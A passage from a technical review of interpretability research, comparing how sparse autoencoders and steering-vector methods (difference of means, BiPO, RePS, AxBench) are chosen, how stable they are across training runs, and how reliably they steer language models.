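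It is hard to know which latents belong together. Comparing their decoder vectors is unreliable because latents for different parts of a shape may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents that fire together, or exclude one another, more than you would expect from their links to other latents. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But they tested their similarity measures on only three concepts, with three latents for each, and they describe grouping as a workaround. Dilution makes grouping harder because latents from the same shape sometimes fire together and sometimes exclude one another.

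Another option is to build the groups into the SAE. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do this in *Structuring Sparsity* by replacing single directions with blocks of a few directions. Their block-sparse featurizers limit the number of active blocks, but the entries within an active block can take any value, including negative ones. A block of two directions can therefore represent the whole circle as one feature.

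They also derived the matching prior. Suppose that each block is present with probability q, and that its entries are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V. With noise variance σ², the most probable code minimizes half the squared error plus

σ² log((1 − q)V/q)

for each active block. For a circle's block with radius 1, q = 0.05 and σ² = 0.01, this penalty is about 0.04. It is the same wherever the point lies in the ball, so it limits which concepts are present without favouring any particular day of the week.

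On synthetic mixtures of known shapes, the blocks that best matched each shape explained 93 to 97 per cent of its variance on average, against about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. A fairer comparison would let the SAE use groups too. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried two ways of grouping an SAE's latents after training. Their data contained 64 straight and 64 curved features, four at a time, and they measured how much of each feature's variance the best match explained:

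| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 36% | 36% |
| SAE, grouped latents | 60% and 65% | 41% and 59% |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 77% | 77% |

Grouping latents recovered much of what single latents missed, so reading them one at a time was part of the problem. Grouping worked less well when concepts tended to occur together, because the methods could mistake two related concepts for parts of one.

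Using blocks also involves assumptions. Jerpelea and Ananthram used blocks of three directions throughout this comparison, and sometimes one block combined three unrelated straight features. Other features were split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. A new rule that made overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. Training with several block sizes at once failed, although the researchers calculated that a good assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss. In two image models, they found that most features were still split among several blocks.

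### Latents that are active on many tokens

Non-negative codes also affect concepts that lie along a straight line. A non-negative latent can represent how far a quantity is above its average or how far it is below, but not both, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense latents, which they define as active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Most latents active on over 30 per cent of tokens had a nearly exact opposite.

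Dense latents reflect something in the model's activations and are not just accidents of training, even though L1 and L0 penalties favour latents that rarely fire. Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on these activations learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of other latents, a new SAE learned dense latents again. An extra penalty against dense latents would therefore force the SAE to represent what they capture in some other way or lose it.

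Some of these latents have understandable roles. Several track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, which a model may need to know at every token. In layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty far more than removing a typical latent's direction.

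Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rare concepts. Their retraining test can't show whether this is right. It shows that a set of directions is used frequently, but dense latents often fire together, so a different set of directions spanning the same space could reconstruct the activations equally well.

Some dense latents also seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and had another language model judge which side of the pair each output resembled. It labelled 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The pairs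 may mark whichever topic is currently active, although the researchers couldn't rule out a fixed meaning that is too abstract to name.

### Concepts that last across tokens

An ordinary SAE encodes each token's activation separately, so it can't use earlier tokens to interpret a direction whose meaning depends on context. Because its loss is a sum over tokens, its prior treats the tokens' codes as independent and assumes that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution throughout a text.

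*Priors in Time* reports that language models' activations fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions in which activations vary grows steadily through a text, and the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current activation. The dependence between tokens is the less serious problem, because a penalty that treats tokens as independent still allows similar neighbouring activations to have similar codes. The growth in dimension is a more direct problem for a TopK SAE, which can use only as many latents for the five-hundredth token as for the first.

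The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part it predicts from earlier tokens and a new part that an ordinary SAE encodes. Only the new part has to be sparse. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. Its predicted part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing component of the activations, while SAE codes scored at most 0.37. In stories, the predicted part stayed similar within an event and changed between events.

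Some of this smoothness comes from the design, since the predicted part is a weighted average over earlier tokens. An intervention provides stronger evidence. The model read long sequences of words that followed a random walk on a small, invented network, so the links between words existed only in that text. For four of the nine words, replacing the predicted part of the code with that of another word changed the model's next prediction to fit the network. None of the other codes tested had this effect.

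Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes that the new parts are independent across tokens, as the paper acknowledges. It also worked less well in a layer about four fifths of the way through a Llama model, where the predicted part no longer dominated the reconstruction. The assumptions of an ordinary SAE may therefore suit later layers better than middle ones.

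## Why dictionaries trained on the same data differ

The three directions that reconstruct a circle can be rotated together by any angle. One SAE might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents, and if the points are spread evenly around the circle, their codes have the same average L1 norm. Since both dictionaries fit the data equally well and incur the same sparsity penalty, which one an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights. Researchers measure how much this matters in practice by training several SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines those weights.

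### Matching two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on the same text in the same order. An SAE's latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched latents between SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents X and Y of the other SAE, and latent B has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1. Both are closest to X, but the algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

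One study paired the latents of two SAEs twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

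A latent without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could identify which passages activated it with 86.5 per cent accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the first latent.

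Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, where training can get stuck. Better training could in principle avoid this, but it would not help with ties like the one on the circle, where both dictionaries already reach the lowest possible loss.

### Which designs agree most

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found that L1 SAEs shared over 90 per cent of their latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared more designs. For each latent, they measured how often other seeds produced a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They called a latent stable if this happened in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it happened in at most 5 per cent. These are their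 results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

At about 60 active latents, the L1 SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs less accurately. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable, so poorer reconstruction does not fully explain the difference in stability. However, the L1 SAE uses nearly three times as many active latents in this comparison.

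Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a different ranking on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed most across seeds. They measured agreement as the average cosine similarity over all matched pairs of decoder vectors, and tuned each design's settings to maximize it. TopK reached about 0.80. Latents that rarely fire lower this average. TopK latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones, and the L1 SAEs had more of these rare latents. Whether L1 or TopK is more stable therefore seems to depend on the measure, the tuning and how many latents rarely fire.

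### Penalizing the weights

If sparse activations aren't enough to determine the dictionary, adding another penalty might help determine it. Jedryszek and Crook kept the usual limit on activations and added an L1 or L2 penalty on the SAE's encoder and decoder weights. In most of their experiments each decoder vector had length 1, so the L2 penalty affected only the encoder.

On images of handwritten digits, the share of live latents that matched across seeds rose from 1.7 per cent without a weight penalty to 14.1 per cent with L1 and 22.5 per cent with L2. A latent was live if its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.1. The gain depended on starting the encoder and decoder from the same random values; with different ones, the share with L2 was only 2.9 per cent.

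They then trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. With the L2 penalty, the share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But at k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. A likely reason is that the penalty shrinks every encoder vector at each training step, while the reconstruction error counteracts this only when the latent fires. The encoder vector of a rarely used latent can shrink until its score never reaches the top 40, and from then on the reconstruction error no longer counteracts the shrinkage.

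The share of matching latents rose mostly because the total number of latents fell. Under 2 per cent of 16,384 is fewer than 330 matching latents, and 35 per cent of 1,699 is about 600. The penalty therefore seems to have increased the number of reproducible latents too, but by a much smaller factor than it increased their share.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the latents could steer the model. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and had a language model describe what activated each one. They then added each latent's decoder vector to Pythia's activations while Pythia continued three prompts, and another model judged whether the text had moved towards the described concept. The success rate was 6.3 per cent without the penalty (57 of 900 attempts) and 13.0 per cent with it (72 of 555).

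The second rate leaves out 115 latents for which the first model produced no valid description. Counting those as failures gives 72 of 900, or 8.0 per cent, and the difference from 6.3 per cent could easily be due to chance. This count may be too harsh, since a latent can influence text in ways nobody managed to describe. But a researcher who picked a live latent at random would have had less than a 13 per cent chance of getting a describable one that worked.

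Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the weight penalty's benefit comes from making the dictionary smaller rather than from finding better latents. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs overlap more is consistent with this. Training an SAE with about 1,700 latents and no weight penalty would test the idea directly, but Jedryszek and Crook left that for future work. The penalty may do something more at higher k. At k = 320, the average absolute cosine between live decoder vectors was 0.028 with the penalty and 0.035 without it, which is about the value for random vectors. At k = 40, where they tested steering, the two figures were almost equal.

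### Different latents in a shared subspace

When a latent fails to reappear in a new SAE, that SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues investigated this with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, all trained on the same activations in the same order, with 64 active latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few latents were near that average, since most reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none.

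The unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents.

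The individual directions changed from run to run, but the space they covered was similar. The researchers found the main directions of variation among the unstable decoder vectors of one SAE, then used them to approximate the unstable vectors of another. The fit was nearly as good as with the second SAE's own main directions.

They reproduced this pattern in synthetic data with 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions. The first 80 concepts pointed in generic directions, and the SAEs recovered them almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 all lay in one plane. Latents for those concepts reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs consistently found a similar low-dimensional space for them. Twenty directions in a plane are highly redundant, so an SAE can represent their combinations in many ways, much as it can rebuild a circle from different sets of directions.

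In GPT-2, however, the shared space is large: the unstable vectors occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620, by a measure that discounts weakly used dimensions. Showing that unstable latents share a space therefore does not come close to identifying a few concepts with several latents each. Gerasimov and colleagues present the planar example as one possible mechanism for instability, not as an explanation of every unstable latent.

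### What more data can settle

More training reduced the share of unstable latents in this study's SAEs, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data more systematically. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from three language models and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the reference, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion:

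| Model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, L1 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, L1 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

Reconstruction converged much sooner. When reconstructions replaced Gemma's own activations, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, scoring 0.7 percentage points lower on a scale where 100 means no loss. Two dictionaries with almost no latents in common could therefore look equivalent in a paper that reports only this measure.

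The L1 SAEs again agreed more than the BatchTopK ones, but the figures may overstate how much independent runs agree. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched latents from Gemma, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents and independent starting weights, this would be extremely unlikely, so the runs probably shared their starting weights.

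They also proved that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. This holds if training comes close to the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents. The circle violates the second condition, so more data reduces sampling error but still leaves more than one dictionary that is equally good under the objective.

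### From stability to truth

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize agreement across seeds, partly because it can indicate whether an SAE has found the true concepts. They draw on a theorem about exact sparse codes. Suppose two dictionaries both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, using at most k active latents for each activation. Suppose also that, within each dictionary, different codes with at most k active latents always produce different reconstructions. The two dictionaries are then identical except for the order and scale of their latents.

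The version they cite guarantees this for a set of

k × (m choose k)²

suitably chosen codes, where m is the number of latents. For m = 4 and k = 2, that is 72. For the GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, it is about 10³⁶³. Fewer may be enough, but real SAEs also leave reconstruction errors, which the theorem does not allow. And a guarantee about exactly k-sparse activations can't tell us whether a model's concepts produce such activations in the first place.

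Song and colleagues showed that dictionaries can differ without being wrong. They trained SAEs with 160 latents to learn 80 synthetic concepts. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between the dictionaries and the true concepts, but only 0.77 between dictionaries from different runs, because each run used the spare latents differently.

Runs can also agree on a wrong answer, which is more worrying. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes this for K-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters. Suppose the data contain three clusters, two of them close together, and K-means is set to find only two. With enough data, an algorithm that always finds the best solution will merge the close pair almost every time, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the three clusters were equally far apart, several mergers would be equally good and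 the result would vary. According to *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020), the stability of such methods with unlimited data depends only on whether their objective has one best solution or several.

The same can happen with SAEs. In the earlier example of hedging, the best single latent was (0.96, 0.29), a mixture of two concepts. That solution is unique, so well-trained runs would all find it and agree perfectly. Lowering k could have a similar effect in real models. In GPT-2, the stable share rose from 49.9 per cent at k = 80 to 61.9 per cent at k = 32, yet the experiments on L0 suggest that too low a limit makes latents mix concepts. However, Song and colleagues found that agreement in synthetic data fell when k was too low or too high, so low stability can sometimes reveal a bad setting.

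A strong enough assumption can remove disagreement between runs. Principal component analysis requires its directions to be perpendicular, and it normally gives the same answer on every run. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), it finds the directions (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85) if the two concepts vary independently by equal amounts. Neither is the direction of "cat" or "happy", but comparing runs with different seeds won't reveal the mistake.

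Dictionaries also agree more easily when many latents are packed into a small space. If a dictionary has seven directions evenly spaced on a circle, any rotation of it puts each direction within 26° of one of the original directions, a cosine of at least 0.90. Any two such dictionaries would therefore share all their latents by the 0.7 criterion.

To check whether their measure is this easy to satisfy, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stability disappeared, although many latents still received descriptions that predicted their activity well. Stability in the trained model therefore reflects structure that the random one lacks. But that structure could still lead SAEs to learn a mixed latent instead of a correct one, as in the hedging example.

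A latent's reappearance across training runs is strong evidence that it is one of the model's own concepts only if artifacts of the penalty reappear much less often than real concepts do. Suppose a latent is equally likely to be a real concept or an artifact. If real concepts reappear in 95 per cent of runs and artifacts in 90 per cent, seeing the latent again raises the probability that it is real from 50 to only 51 per cent. If we also change the penalty, and artifacts then reappear in only 20 per cent of runs while real concepts still reappear in 95 per cent, the probability rises to 83 per cent.

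Retraining with a different penalty helps show whether a latent is an artifact only if the new penalty makes a different assumption. TopK and BatchTopK both impose a hard limit on active latents, so finding the same latent with both is weak evidence that it isn't an artifact of the penalty. L1 and TopK differ more, but both can favour a "pig" latent that absorbs "mammal". Finding the same latent with L1 and TopK would therefore be better evidence against an artifact of shrinkage than against absorption.

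## What selects a steering vector

Researchers can test a steering vector more directly than an SAE latent, by adding it to a model's activations and checking whether the output changes as intended. But many vectors can pass this test, so the method used to find the vector still determines which one researchers present as, say, "the politeness direction".

### Vectors computed from activations

Suppose each pair of contrasting prompts gives an activation difference dᵢ, and we want the single vector v that is closest to all of them. Minimizing the average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² gives the average of the dᵢ, which is the difference of means. Adding an L2 penalty λ‖v‖² only shortens this vector, while an L1 penalty λ‖v‖₁ also changes its direction. If the average difference is (1, 0.2) and λ = 0.4, L2 gives (0.71, 0.14) and L1 gives (0.8, 0).

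The difference of means has no regularization penalty, but it assumes that the same shift suits every input. It is the optimal direction for reading a concept from Gaussian classes only if the noise within each class is isotropic (equally strong in every direction), in which case Fisher's discriminant points the same way.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with several others, including principal component analysis on the activations of texts that contain the concept. This analysis returns the direction in which those activations vary most, which may have little to do with the concept. Adding texts without the concept may not help. If the class means differ by (2, 0) and the variances within each class are 0.5 and 4, the total variances are 1.5 and 4, so the first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the difference of means. Its sign is also arbitrary,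 because the activations vary equally along w and −w.

A probe's weights are a filter for detecting a concept, so adding them to an activation may move it in a direction that the concept itself never moves it. To steer with an SAE, researchers normally add a latent's decoder vector. Training for reconstruction and sparsity sets that vector before anyone names the concept, so labelled examples can only help researchers choose among the existing latents.

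### Vectors trained on the model's output

One can also train v to change the model's output instead of averaging activations. The simplest objective raises the probability of example responses that contain the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues extended this with ReFT-r1, which uses one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Its L1 penalty applies to the detection scores of all tokens except the k highest, not to the vector's entries. This builds in the assumption that a concept appears in few tokens, but not that it occupies few neurons.

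Other methods learn from preferences between two responses. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO). Each training question comes with a target response, such as one that seeks power, and an opposite response. Let u be the amount by which steering increases the log-probability of the target response, minus the corresponding increase for the opposite response. BiPO minimizes

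log(1 + e^(−βu))

with β = 0.1. At random, half of the training steps subtract v instead of adding it and swap the two responses, so that −v learns to produce the opposite behaviour.

This is the logistic loss with βu as the score. If steering raises the target's log-probability by 6 and lowers the opposite's by 4, then u = 10 and the loss is 0.31. At u = 30 the loss is 0.05. It never reaches zero, so BiPO has no explicit margin, whereas a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βu), would be zero for u ≥ 10. For small v, u is approximately g·v, where g is the gradient of u, so BiPO resembles a logistic probe trained on gradients instead of activations. The theorem that logistic probes approach the maximum margin doesn't apply to BiPO, because the approximation fails as v grows.

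BiPO includes weight decay, an L2-like pull towards zero, but its effect is small. For the power-seeking vector, Cao and colleagues used 642 examples in batches of 4 for 20 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. With their settings, weight decay would shrink an entry of the vector v by only about 4 per cent over the whole run. The step sizes matter more, since they let each entry move by roughly 0.8 at most. The number of epochs therefore limits v's largest entry rather than its L2 norm.

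Later users have tuned training time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a search over layers and checkpoints (at 10, 15 and 20 epochs) for BiPO vectors that made Llama-3.1 models more or less relationship-seeking.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It compares the two responses' log-probabilities per token, without subtracting their values in the unsteered model. One part of the loss rewards the concept response when v is added, and another rewards the ordinary response when any positive component along v is removed from each activation. RePS adapts an earlier objective, SimPO, but drops its requirement that the preferred response lead by a set margin. It also uses no weight decay.

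RePS gives extra weight to concept responses that are unlikely under the unsteered model. If the unsteered log-probabilities are −60 for the ordinary response and −160 for the concept response, the weight is 100. Suppose steering then brings the log-probability per token to −2 for the ordinary response and −0.5 for the concept response. The concept response is now much more likely per token, but the score is 100 × (−0.5) + 2 = −48, so the loss is still about 48. In such cases RePS mostly raises the probability of the concept response, as the simpler objective does. This may be why Wu, Yu and colleagues found high cosine similarities between vectors trained with the two objectives.

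### How a penalty settles a tie

Suppose that adding v = (v₁, v₂) to the activations of two neurons changes an output by 2v₁ + v₂, to first order, and that we want a change of 2. Every vector of the form (t, 2 − 2t) achieves this. The one with the smallest L2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), with a length of 0.89, and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0). As with the probes earlier, minimizing the L2 norm spreads the vector over both neurons, while minimizing the L1 norm uses only one.

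The L1 and L2 vectors can differ in their side effects. If the text's fluency falls by v₂, the L2 vector lowers it by 0.4 and the L1 vector leaves it unchanged. If fluency instead falls by v₁ − 2v₂, the L2 vector leaves it unchanged and the L1 vector lowers it by 1. Since the intended effect is the same size for both vectors, measuring side effects can help to choose between them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath generalize the tie to a whole model. For small pushes, adding v changes the output scores for all possible next tokens by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. An L2 penalty breaks this tie by choosing the shortest vector, which has no component in the null space. An L1 penalty can also give a unique answer, and they cite a theorem under which it recovers the true vector. The theorem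 requires the true vector to be sparse and J to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, and they warn that the second condition usually doesn't hold automatically. In the two-neuron example, L1 would return (1, 0) even if the true vector were (0.8, 0.4).

### Are the equivalent vectors doing anything?

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how large the null space is. J has about 50,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and about 4,000 columns, so it could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions have almost no effect, but they did not measure how many. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are equivalent on a set of prompts only if v₀ is in the null space for every prompt in the set. The null space the prompts share can shrink as they become more varied.

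The experiments compared difference-of-means vectors with principal components for five traits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two kinds of vector had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar trait scores. This may not show that very different vectors can steer equally well, because two vectors that barely steer would also produce similar scores, and the paper gives no numerical trait score for unsteered text.

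Another version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, covers formality, politeness and humour, and scores text by counting marker words and stylistic features. It compares v with v plus a random perpendicular vector at strengths from 0 to 2. The formality scores differ by less than 0.023, which the paper describes as a deviation of under 2.5 per cent. That implies scores of about 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which leaves little room for steering to make the text more formal. This version also lists results for the random vector alone, apparently as percentages of the score with v, and they range from 95.6 to 101.5 per cent. If that reading is right, the random vector produced about as much of each trait as v did.

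The length of the random vector v⊥ also matters. The stated procedure is to choose v⊥ so that v′ = v + v⊥ has about the same length as v. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, and to keep the increase below 1 per cent, v⊥ must be shorter than about 0.14 times the length of v. That turns the direction by at most about 8 degrees. An appendix instead gives v⊥ a length of 1, but without knowing the length of v, we can't tell whether that is a large or a small change.

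In the five-trait version, a perpendicular vector as long as v shifted the model's output scores 54 to 105 per cent as far as v did. A vector in the null space would not shift them at all, so the similar trait scores must have another explanation. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a random perturbation changes the output in ways that don't add up to a change in the trait. That is plausible, but it would also be true if politeness had one correct direction and the researchers had added noise to it.

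The paper gives no rule for choosing the sign of a principal component w, and using −w instead would turn a cosine of −0.54 into 0.54. In spaces of 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.1, so some of these components were clearly related to the difference of means, v. Adding a component with a cosine of −0.54 also subtracts about half of v, if the two vectors are equally long. If v made text more polite, adding that component should make it less polite, unless the rest of the component compensated. The similar scores again suggest that neither vector had much effect on the measure.

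Another experiment varied the type of prompt and measured the gap between the scores for v and v′ in standard deviations. The gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, and even on ordinary prompts it was 0.22 to 0.44. The paper calls most of these gaps small, but if v itself moved the score by only 0.4 standard deviations, a gap of 0.4 would be as large as the whole steering effect.

### Different vectors with a measured effect

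In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that different vectors can steer similarly, because they compared every result with the unsteered model. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 datasets of two-answer questions, with each dataset about a behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, they computed difference-of-means vectors from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an answer, an instruction or worked examples. They measured how much each vector increased the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour.

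All seven formats had a positive effect on average, and none clearly outperformed the others. Yet vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples in the same format had cosines above 0.99, so sampling error does not explain the difference. Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first entry, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) steer equally well, although their cosine is 0.1. The vectors from the seven formats differ because of the prompts, which no penalty on v would have revealed.

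Steering also moved the model's preference the wrong way for about a third of the test questions, which the average effect does not show. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

Braun and colleagues found that behaviours tended to be easier to steer when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. The same was true when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the difference of means.

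Agreement is linked to effect size partly because higher agreement produces a longer steering vector. If every activation difference has length 1, the length of their average equals the average cosine similarity between the differences and that average. A dataset with an average cosine of 0.2 then gives a vector a third as long as one with an average cosine of 0.6. Braun and colleagues mostly added each vector at its original length, so datasets with low agreement would have received a weaker push. But for small pushes, shortening a vector should not reverse its effect, so length can't explain the cases where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

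Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to using a single linear shift for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. For example, if half of the inputs need a shift of (0, 1) and the other half need (0, −1), the average shift is zero, and no constant vector works for both halves. L1 and L2 penalties would not help, because the result is still one constant vector. The correlations fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as a poor choice of prompts. The experiments also covered only one model and only questions with two possible answers.

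### Comparing the rules

AxBench tests steering on open-ended text. It covers 500 concepts per layer and provides 144 training examples for each. A language model gives each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a vector that hardly adds the concept scores poorly even if the responses are fluent and follow the instruction. For example, ratings of 0.2, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 0.5.

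Among the methods that act on activations, including a linear probe's weights and the difference of means, only ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning at steering. However, the difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. This is surprising because filters should be better at detection, but 144 texts may be too few to learn which noise to cancel. Labelling every token of a positive text as an example of the concept may also have hurt the filters.

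Wu, Yu and colleagues later tested the trained objectives on the same concepts. These are the steering scores for two layers each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| RePS vector | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Vector trained to raise response probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
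| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| BiPO vector | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SAE latent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Except for BiPO, the methods that train on the output scored at least about twice as high as the difference of means. The choice between RePS and the simpler objective mattered much less. On Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, RePS scored 1.23 and 1.27, slightly higher than the simpler objective at 1.22 and 1.23. Prompting scored higher than both, at 1.49 and 1.55. The comparison with the difference of means isn't entirely fair, because Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned the trained methods extensively but copied the older methods' scores from AxBench.

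BiPO's poor result contrasts with Cao and colleagues' own experiments, in which adding a BiPO vector made Llama-2-7B-chat answer 73 per cent of a set of malicious questions, while a difference-of-means vector left the figure at zero. But they computed the difference-of-means vector from activations at an answer letter they had appended. When they let the model continue from such a letter, it often refused or contradicted the answer, so those activations may not have represented the behaviour well.

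AxBench's concepts are also harder for BiPO's objective. One example requires a list of noble houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* to include online gambling vocabulary. BiPO measures improvement relative to the unsteered model, so raising such a response's log-probability from −160 to −130 makes the loss small, even though the model would still almost never produce it. Wu, Yu and colleagues also suspect that the comparison with the unsteered model limits BiPO's performance.

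SAE latents scored low on AxBench even though the benchmark took its concepts from descriptions of those SAEs' own latents. Such a description usually summarizes what activates a latent, which may differ from what its decoder vector makes the model write. Wu, Arora and colleagues also tried choosing the latent that best separated the training examples, but this again selects for detecting a concept rather than steering toward it. The low scores therefore apply to SAE latents chosen in these ways and don't show that the dictionary lacks useful steering directions.

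### Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE

An SAE can also be used to interpret a steering vector obtained in another way, by passing the vector through the encoder and seeing which latents become active. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed that this can be misleading, because a steering vector is unlike the activations on which the SAE was trained and can have meaningful negative components along the SAE's directions, which the code cannot represent.

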